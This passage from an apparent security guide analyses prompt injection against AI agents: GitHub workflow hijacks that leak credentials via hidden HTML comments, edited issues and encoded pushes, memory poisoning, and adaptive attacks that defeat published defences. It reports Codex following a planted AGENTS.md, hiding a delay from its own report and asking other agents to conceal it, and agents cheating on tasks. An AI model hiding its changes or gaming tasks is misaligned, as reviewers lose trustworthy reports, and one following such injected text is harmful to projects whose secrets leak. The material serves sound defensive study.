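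Each of these defences would have stopped some cruder attack. Together they still failed to stop this one, because none of them covered the combination of a readable key and a public comment, and because JAW could adapt one text to all of them at once. Google acknowledged the flaw, fixed it and paid a bounty.

The team also measured how many attempts it took to get past such layers, using nine combinations of an action and a model. It ran three trials on each, with at most ten attempts per trial. On average, JAW needed between 1.0 and 2.3 attempts to get the model to make a tool call involving sensitive information, and between 2.3 and 6.0 to complete the attack. Two older attack methods never completed an attack against the Gemini or Qwen actions, whose harnesses restrict the agent's commands. Both succeeded with at least two models on a third action, which lacks strong restrictions of this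 kind.

Restrictions in code therefore gave more protection than warnings and training, but part of that protection depended on what the attacker didn't know. JAW succeeded in all nine combinations when it had the results of its tool tests, but failed in four when the team withheld them. An attacker can learn the same things about an open-source action by running a copy of it. The models were versions of Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and Qwen 3, all older than the current ones. Newer models may refuse more often, but changing the model still leaves the key within reach.

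### When a maintainer starts the agent

Fendley and colleagues call this direct triggering because the attacker's own comment started the Gemini agent. They call it indirect triggering when only project members can start the agent, so an attacker has to wait for a member to run it on something the attacker wrote. One of their examples is a workflow in the Streamlit project that starts when someone labels an issue, which is normally a maintainer's task.

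Reserving the trigger helps if the member would notice an attack. The paper describes two ways around this. One is an invisible prompt, in which the attacker puts instructions where the member is unlikely to see them. For example, GitHub does not display HTML comments (notes inside a page's source text), but an agent that receives the source gets them in full. Attackers can also use collapsed sections and invisible characters.

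The second way, known as a time-of-check to time-of-use attack, is to change the content after the check. The attacker posts something harmless, waits until the member approves it, and edits it before the agent fetches it. Labelling pull requests as safe before testing them has the same weakness. An agent that fetches the same issue again later in a long run may give the attacker more time to make the edit.

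A workflow could close both gaps by saving the text the member saw and giving the agent only that copy. This would not stop an injection that the member saw but failed to recognize. It would also require care outside GitHub. If one of the shop's staff presses a button to have the agent answer an email, that person has approved only what the mail program displayed, which may be less than the email contains.

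### Disclosures and repairs

In April 2026, Aonan Guan, one of the paper's co-authors, and researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed related flaws in three agents. The attacks used GitHub to deliver the instructions and return the stolen credentials, so the attacker needed no server.

One of the three was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that searches proposed code for vulnerabilities. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the action put the title of a pull request into the prompt without cleaning it. Guan's title made the agent run commands and publish the project's Anthropic key and repository token as though they were security findings. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Google paid $1,337 for a similar flaw in its Gemini action.

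GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three runtime controls: a filter that removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, a scanner that checked output for secrets, and a network firewall. A person also had to assign the issue to Copilot, so Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment. The filter left secrets in the environment of the program that launched the commands, the same gap as in Google's action. The scanner did not recognize the secrets once the agent had encoded them. The firewall allowed pushes to GitHub, which are part of the agent's job, and the stolen data left in an ordinary push. Techzine reports that four credentials leaked in the demonstration. GitHub first described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500.

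A company can pay a researcher for reporting a flaw without telling the people who use the product. Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему*, a Ukrainian article based on reporting by The Register, states that all three companies confirmed the flaws but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability. Guan said he knew of users who were still running a vulnerable version and might never find out. Many workflows name an exact version of each action they use, so they don't get a repaired version until somebody changes the version number.

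More flaws followed in August. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* summarizes Novee Security's findings on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. The Gemini flaw, rated 10 out of 10, again exposed credentials held by the program that launched the agent's commands. In a Codex workflow that checks for duplicate issues, an attacker could get one run of the agent to leave a file that influenced a second run. When a design splits a job between two agents, the second is therefore only as safe as the files it takes from the first.

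The vendors fixed these flaws, at least two of which received CVE numbers. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action as the first safe versions. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. When Fendley and colleagues wrote their paper, they had received seven acknowledgments and seven fixes or mitigations for their own reports.

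### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers uncovered all of these flaws, and PointGuard AI noted that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the August flaws when Novee disclosed them. There is less evidence of real attempts on agents, but the hackerbot-claw campaign is one early case. Datadog counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the hackerbot-claw account across nine repositories between February 27 and March 2, 2026. Most of the attacks that Orca Security lists exploited ordinary workflow flaws, but one aimed a prompt injection at a workflow built on Claude. The injection was noticed and blocked.

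The best count comes from Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from readers but agents receive. After language models screened the hidden text, the researchers removed the projects' own templates and reviewed the rest by hand. They confirmed 43 attacks in 32 repositories, about one attack for every 3.3 million items. Only 32 of the 1,019 items that the screening had labelled as attacks turned out to be attacks, so a count without manual review could have been wrong by a factor of more than 20.

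The attacks were few but well targeted. Twenty-four addressed a specific kind of agent that the project ran, such as one that sorts new issues, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the workflow first. Nineteen were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Four of these were in the Gemini CLI repository, including one from July 2026 that tried to expose the repository token.

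Of the 43 attempts, 19 were meant to obtain secrets, 16 to make the agent do unrelated work, and eight to forge its verdict, for instance by telling it to pass an issue through a security check. The attempts to get unrelated work seem less alarming because a single account wrote 11 of them, in its own repositories, asking visiting agents to promote its work. Some of the other attempts may be security research. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, but the study counted them because those services can also receive real secrets.

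The study covers only hidden text, so it misses attacks like Guan's pull request title, which anyone could read. It also counts attempts, without establishing whether any of the 43 worked on its real target. Nakibly and Babo replayed them against five recent models with simulated tools. Four models never complied. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, followed eight of the 43, or 19%. It obeyed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Small models are an obvious choice for sorting every new issue, so the result is relevant to real projects. But it probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because each model responded only once to each fixed text, while JAW rewrote its text after every failure.

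### What GitHub has changed

Removing HTML comments before the text reached the model stopped all eight successful attacks in the replay, and Nakibly and Babo note that one platform already does this. But two thirds of the hidden messages to agents that they found came from projects coordinating their own agents, and a blanket filter would delete those too. They recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it, though this would not remove injections in visible text.

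GitHub's March roadmap would go further, but its workflow-specific secrets and outgoing firewall were still plans when Techzine reported on Guan's findings. Tying secrets to workflows would prevent an agent that sorts issues from accessing, for example, the key for publishing releases. The firewall would block attacks that send data to an outside server, as several of the 43 tried to do. Neither would clearly have prevented the theft from Google's action, because the Gemini workflow needs its own model key and the stolen data was sent out through a GitHub comment.

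The default policy against the `pull_request_target` trigger is further along, but it does not cover issue comments, which started six of the nine GitHub cases that Fendley and colleagues list individually.

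## How untrusted text becomes an instruction

A stranger's text can hijack an agent only by influencing which tool call the model proposes. Databases had a similar problem with text from web forms, which programmers can now fix reliably. Prompt injection looks like that attack from outside, but the mechanisms differ at the point where the database fix applies. David C has noticed that many people with web security experience assume the two attacks work the same way.

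### What a parameterized query guarantees

Suppose the shop's website lets customers check an order by typing its number, and the program pastes whatever they type directly into a database command. The database receives the combined string and parses it to determine which parts are commands and which are values. A customer can therefore type punctuation that ends the value early, causing the database to treat the rest of the text as a command. This is SQL injection, the same kind of flaw as pasting an issue title into a shell script.

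A parameterized query keeps the command and the value apart:

```sql
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?
```

1. The program sends the database this command, with a question mark in place of the value.
2. The database parses it and settles what it will do: find the rows with a given order number and return their status.
3. The program supplies the customer's text separately.
4. The database compares that text with the order numbers it holds.

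The customer's text doesn't affect the parsing, so text that looks like a command matches no order. This holds for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives the whole prompt, including the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket, as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separate parsing step. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through layers where earlier tokens influence later ones. The result is a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the tool call is complete. Every token in the prompt can affect that tool call, including the tokens in the customer's ticket.

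Message roles, such as system, user and tool, reach the model as special tokens, or tags, around the text. The model learns in training to treat text according to its role, but nothing forces it to do so.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well role tags separate user text from tool output in four models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's tags and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from the model's internal numbers which tags surrounded a token. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then relabelled the users' messages in real conversations as tool results. If the tags determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have identified it as tool output. Instead it gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user,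 and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

Adding a sentence to a web page that attributed the next words to the user had a similar effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% when it rated the command most like user text. The command stayed the same but the wording around it varied, so confusion about roles may not explain the whole difference. The four models are also fairly small, and the team has not tested larger ones.

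### The NCSC's argument

David C's article for the NCSC, published on December 8, 2025, draws a conclusion about what defenders can hope for. The argument runs as follows:

1. SQL injection and similar flaws arise when a system executes data as an instruction.
2. The right fix makes the system enforce the difference between the two, which is possible because a database or processor handles instructions and data differently.
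3. A language model makes no such distinction. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
4. Detecting attacks, training the model to prioritize genuine instructions and marking the data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, which makes the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

The second premise overstates how natural the difference between instructions and data was. A processor's memory can hold either, and engineers had to add a way to mark regions as not executable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers got around this protection by reusing code that was already in executable memory. Still, the protection shows that engineers can add a distinction to a technology that began without one.

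The third premise is true of current models, but next-token prediction describes a model's output and doesn't rule out a reliable label on each input token. The article states in one place that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and in another that "the risk can't be mitigated". The premises support only the first, weaker claim. The difference hardly matters to a company choosing a model today, since no current model offers a guarantee.

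*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation of instructions and data that relies on the model, but it lists as an open research question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps the two apart.

### Attempts to build the separation

Researchers first needed to define what they were trying to build. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They add a small unrelated request *x*, called a probe (a different thing from Ye's classifier), first to one input and then to the other, and measure how much the output changes:

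sep(*g*) = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

*D* measures how different two sets of possible outputs are. A model that joins its two inputs scores zero, because it gets the same text either way. A model that carries out only the requests in the instruction input should score high.

The formula is impractical to calculate for real models, so the test checks their output for telltale words. In one example, the task is to judge whether a statement is positive or negative, and the data also contains a probe, which is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question. The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instructions.

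Nine models scored between 13% and 73%. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised the average for seven of them from 37.5% to 95.5%. But it also made them less useful, because the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to fell from 68% to 50%. GPT-4 reached 95% with a carefully chosen prompt and no such loss, but it was also used to help write the test. These models are now old, and the paper says that experiments like these cannot prove separation impossible. A score of 95% would not be a guarantee either, since an attacker can look for the cases in the other 5%.

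*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as voices. Callers who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. The Microsoft team saw no straightforward way to do the same with the language models of the time.

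*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) takes a step in that direction by changing the embeddings. Normally the word "refund" starts with the same embedding whether it appears in the shop's instructions or in a customer's ticket. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, splitting its numbers into pairs and replacing each pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*). The surrounding software decides what to rotate based on where the text came from, so nothing a customer types can change whether their text is rotated.

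The team then fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary examples containing no attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7%, for models that had only tags and a warning, to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The label is reliable, but the model still has to learn how to use it. The paper also covers only single exchanges with fixed roles. An agent works over many rounds, and its own output may repeat or summarize untrusted text, so someone would have to decide how to label that output.

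### Instructions the agent is supposed to follow

Even perfect separation would cause problems, because agents often have good reason to follow instructions they find in data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the examples of following links and learning to use an API from a web page. A developer who asks a coding agent to get a project running wants it to follow the repository's setup guide, even if strangers wrote the guide. When one of the shop's customers asks for a reply to a different email address, that request is also untrusted text, and an agent that treated it purely as data could summarize it but not fulfil it.

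Designers therefore need a rule for which of these instructions an agent may follow, and with what authority. Web browsers face a similar problem because pages often load scripts from other companies' servers. The browser can identify the address each script came from, the site's owner can list the permitted addresses, and embedded content can run in a restricted frame. Agents have no reliable equivalent, because the source of an instruction is hard to establish and its limits often depend on the model following them. Agents also encounter new instructions as they work, whereas a website's owner chooses which scripts to include.

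This kind of mistake doesn't require an attacker. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injection, where a model acts on instructions meant for a human reader. In an example from Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, a friendly email about a team event asks its recipient to send a confirmation. The model had instructions to summarize the email and never obey requests in it, but it still issued a call to send the confirmation.

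### Who can write to the prompt

An agent's exposure depends on who can write to each source of text in its prompt.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Why it may pass as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tickets | Anyone who can contact the operator | They contain genuine requests |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its visitors | The agent fetched the page for its task |
| Tool results | The tool's provider, and anyone whose text the tool returns | The agent asked for them |
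| Tool descriptions and add-on skills | Whoever publishes or updates them | Their purpose is to instruct the model |
| Project instruction files | Contributors, and any program that can write to the folder | The harness loads them as the project's own rules |
| Dependencies | Their maintainers, and anyone who compromises them | The project already runs their code |
| Stored memory | The agent, after reading any of the other channels | It looks like the user's own preferences |
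| Other agents | Anyone who can influence those agents | They are part of the same system |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. They enter the prompt with the tool list, so a malicious description can influence the model before it calls any tool. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) treats descriptions and results as equally untrusted, since an outside provider controls both.

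Text can also lose the record of its origin when it moves from one channel to another. This happened with ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores information across conversations. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024 and made it available to free and most paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). That month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack he called SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* is his account.

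The attack began when ChatGPT read an untrusted document or website containing injected text that made the model save malicious instructions to memory. Those instructions applied in later conversations, even if the user never reopened the source. They made the macOS app load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's data included in the image's address. A single injection could expose everything the user typed from then on, along with every reply.

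OpenAI fixed the macOS app so that memories could no longer be used to send data out this way. According to a press report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, Rehberger said that untrusted content remained a problem. The fix does not control what gets into memory. To do that, the application would need to record where each memory came from, or ask the user before saving anything that an outside document prompted.

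### A dependency that writes the agent's instructions

*Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Daniel Vaughan's blog, 2026) reports that Codex loads a project's AGENTS.md instruction files before starting work and keeps them in effect for the whole session. The stranger in *GitInject* needed a pull request to supply such a file. NVIDIA's security researchers published findings in April 2026 showing that a malicious dependency could also write one.

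NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a developer asked Codex to change the greeting in a small program. The program used a library the team had built for the test. When the build ran the library, the library checked for a setting that identifies a Codex environment and then wrote an AGENTS.md instruction file. Codex followed the instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. It hid the change from its own report and left a code comment asking whichever agent summarized the pull request not to mention the delay. The attack didn't need internet access, which the developer had turned off for the agent.

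OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. NVIDIA also acknowledges that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment. OpenAI's point about access is strong, because a library that can write AGENTS.md can probably edit the program directly. The agent mainly helps hide the change, since it submits it under a description of the work the developer requested. A reviewer who relies on the summary may miss the delay, though it is visible in the code. NVIDIA's test does not measure how much more often such a change would get through review.

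### What model-level defences can promise

Spotlighting is Hines and colleagues' name for ways of marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the rest of the prompt. The simplest is delimiting, which puts symbols around the text and adds an instruction to obey nothing between them. An attacker who learns the symbols can insert a closing one so that the text after it appears to be outside. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so a ticket might read "One^of^the^mugs^arrived^cracked". The harness can generate a new random marker for every prompt. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *N*ᵏ chance of guessing it. Encoding rewrites the whole text in another form, such as base64. The model must decode it as it works, and weaker models make mistakes.

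A random marker makes it very unlikely that an attacker has forged the marking, but it cannot ensure that the model treats the marked text as untrusted. Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Google's team inserted markers every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected commands. They expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, much of the protection comes from garbling the command, and the model may not be using the markers to identify untrusted text at all.

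Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give system text priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool results. Ye and colleagues point out that training against injections might teach a model to recognize where text came from or only to recognize familiar attacks. The first would also work against new attacks, but they conclude that current defences mostly rely on the second. This reliance can make a model less useful, because one that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file may refuse its own user. They also found that the further a token was from the start of a long system prompt, the less the model represented it as system text, and adding more system tags did not help. A refund limit on the fifth page of the shop's instructions may therefore carry less weight than one on the first.

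An injection classifier is a separate filter, often another model, that checks text for attacks. David C warns against lists of banned phrases because attackers can reword a request in endless ways. A trained classifier can recognize more variations, but the wording alone may not show whether a request is an attack. Hines and colleagues point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when it arrives in a document.

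AttnLocate, the detector that Gao and colleagues built, estimates who is really requesting a tool call, which is information a reference monitor needs and the harness normally lacks. It uses the model's attention values, which indicate how strongly each part of the prompt contributed to the output, to identify the passage that guided the proposed call. It then checks whether whoever supplied that passage has enough authority for the call.

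In tests on two collections of attacks, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. At those rates, it would miss about one unauthorized call in 15, and an agent making 10,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger 670 false alarms. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model through an API would have to rely on the provider to run the detector.

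### False data without an instruction

An attacker can manipulate an agent without giving it an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can corrupt an agent's actions, for example by ending up in the arguments of a tool call. A customer might claim that an intact mug arrived cracked, and the agent would then refund half the order, as the shop's policy requires. Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT, including that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix, and these influenced later conversations. Separating instructions from data would not stop false data from having these effects, just as parameterizing a database query does not stop it from storing a false address.

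The shop's original workflow avoided some of this because it took the delivery date and price from the database, which customers could not change. The agent's refund tool can do the same for late parcels. The shop has no such record of a cracked mug, so it would have to ask for a photograph, which the customer also supplies, or decide how much it will refund on the customer's word.

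## Why a probabilistic operator changes the analysis

Once the shop has tested its first workflow on one order that qualifies for a refund, it knows what will happen to the next such order, because the code and the database determine the outcome. The agent, however, applies its refund policy through a model that assigns probabilities to possible next steps. One correct refund in a test is therefore weaker evidence about how the agent will handle the next ticket, and an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated.

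### Four differences from a fixed workflow

The same input can lead to different actions. The software around a model normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one ticket can end in a refund while an identical one is referred to staff. Developers can make the software always choose the most probable token, which removes most of this variation, but customers may still get different decisions if they word the same complaint differently. The variation also gives attackers a reason to retry a refused request, whereas resubmitting a request that the form rejected gains nothing unless the order has changed.

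Nobody has written down the agent's possible sequences of actions. The workflow has only two possible sequences, since a request either leads to a refund and an email or goes to staff. The agent has four tools, and in runs of up to ten calls it could use them in 1,398,100 different sequences, not counting the different amounts and addresses it might supply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can choose permissions in advance because each app performs a fixed set of tasks. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change during the conversation.

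Testers have the same difficulty. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* points out that a benchmark grading only the model's next tool call misses harm that comes three steps later or through a different tool. The shop can still restrict each call, since there are only four tools. But calls that look harmless individually can do damage together, as when the agent looks up one customer's order and then emails another customer.

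Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end of the range, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are averages over 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so they don't show how often agents cheat in everyday use. If the shop judged its agent by the number of tickets it closed, it might find the agent closing tickets without resolving them. Workflows have bugs too, but those recur under the same conditions, and a programmer can find them in the code.

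A new model or setting can change the agent's behaviour even when the shop's own code stays the same. Cisco tested 15 models with attacks spread over several user messages. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, these succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time, but only 43.5% with its reasoning mode on. The attacks came from the user and not from a document, so the rates do not carry over to indirect injection, but such a large gap from one setting is a good reason to rerun security tests after any change. If a provider updates the model behind an unchanged name, the shop's history will not record the change, as the project's history did when an AI tool's edit broke Snowflake's workflow.

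### What repetition does to a small probability

Suppose each attempt to manipulate the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If *p* is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance. Sending a ticket takes almost no effort or money. Under this formula, making a model ten times as resistant mostly means that the attacker has to send ten times as many tickets to have the same chance of success.

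A 1% error rate would be excellent for sorting tickets by subject, since staff can correct the occasional mistake. The same rate is a bigger problem when someone is attacking the system, because the attacker chooses what to attempt and may need to succeed only once.

Real attempts are not independent. If one text in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, an attacker who picked a text at random would have a 1% chance of success, and sending the same text 300 times would not raise it. Actual models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Several published results for Anthropic's Claude models give success rates for both one attempt and many, so we can check how far off the formula is. The figures below for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus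 5 from a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The predictions apply the formula to the one-attempt rate.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
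| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

All five measured rates are below the formula's prediction, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Repetition still raised the rate for Opus 4.5 from about one in 20 to nearly two in three.

An attacker who learns from failures pushes the other way. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that attempt *i* succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

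1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This version does not assume independence. If the attacker keeps sending the same text, *p*ᵢ tends to fall, because each failure is evidence that the text is ineffective. If the attacker revises the text each time, *p*ᵢ can rise. With invented numbers, an attacker who starts at 0.1% and gains 0.1 percentage points with each revision has a 56% chance of succeeding within 40 attempts, compared with 4% without the improvement. JAW, the program that hijacked GitHub workflows, improved its text in this way.

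### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one's design (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences address prompt injection, and the other two mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

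The attacks share a loop: propose some texts, score how close each comes to the goal, keep the best, and use them to produce the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress.
- Search methods have a language model produce variations on the most successful texts so far.
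- Human red-teaming relies on people's ingenuity, in this case that of more than 500 participants in an online competition.

The team chose whichever method seemed most likely to work against each defence. These are the results for the defences against injection:

| Type of defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording that marks untrusted text (spotlighting) or repeats the user's task after it | Above 95% for both; fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time |
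| Training the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2%; success in every case tried for StruQ |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | Above 90% for three filters and 71% for a fourth, PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know | 76% for MELON, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how it worked; success in every case for Data Sentinel |

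MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the untrusted text probably caused them. The search was not designed to evade this check, but it still found texts that did so by affecting only the real run. An attacker who knew about the check could search for such texts directly.

These percentages are not the chance that a single email succeeds, because each attack came at the end of a long search. The attackers also had advantages that the shop's customers lack. Against the filters, for example, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues defend these generous assumptions because they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, and they don't consider a few days of rented computing a serious obstacle. The human results weaken the objection about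 feedback. With only limited information and feedback, the competition's participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

All 12 defences depend on how some model reacts to text. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or filters alone, but they do not apply to a refund limit set in the harness's code, because no wording can change that limit. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

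### How often current models fail

*p* depends heavily on the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), a paper mainly about agent frameworks, summarizes a test of 27 models. The 12 cheaper models, described in the paper as suited to high-volume use, attempted an unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 18.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air.

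In these trials, the injected text presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. In separate paired tests, this framing raised the attempt rate over a crude demand for the same action from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. A model that resists obvious attacks may therefore do much worse against plausible ones.

The averages come from one researcher's own benchmark, and the paper gives no paired confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. Both groups include models with high rates, so choosing a flagship model does not guarantee a low one. The rates count attempts rather than breaches, because the test harness blocked every real transfer of money or data. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it agrees with Nakibly and Babo's replay, in which only a small model complied. An organization that picks a cheap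 model to process thousands of tickets may raise both *p* and *n*.

Developers publish newer figures in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany a model's release. The passage Schneier quotes compares models on an indirect injection benchmark built by Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate against GPT-5.5 was 20.8%, so a newer model is not always much safer. These figures come from a company comparing its product with its competitors', though an outside firm designed the test.

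Gray Swan has since published its own results. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which companies can download and run themselves, failed 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan now lists a version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, so these rates may not be comparable with those in Anthropic's July report.

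*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an October 2026 robustness score of 97.13% for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol. If that means 2.87% of single attempts succeed, an attacker who made 24 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

A single model's attack success rate also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. VentureBeat also describes a later report on Opus 4.8, which gave a success rate of 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The later test used an adaptive attack tool and may have little in common with the earlier one,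 so the higher rate doesn't show that coding agents got worse.

Another set of scenarios can produce very different results. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 scenarios and found that every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, sells AI safety services and has an interest in alarming results, as a developer does in reassuring ones. The shop would learn more from a test on its own tickets with its own four tools than from either party's results.

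### What a clean test can show

Suppose the shop runs *n* independent attacks on its agent and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the shop can calculate how high it might plausibly be. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

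The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000.

By the repetition formula, if the success rate per attempt is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes *n* attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test in which all 300 attacks fail therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance that at least one of another 300 would succeed. To be reassuring, a test must include many more attacks than an attacker can attempt.

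For example, attackers had no success against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were an independent sample of the ones an attacker might use, the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be 2.3%. This is strong evidence of improvement, but it is not enough to show that the problem has gone.

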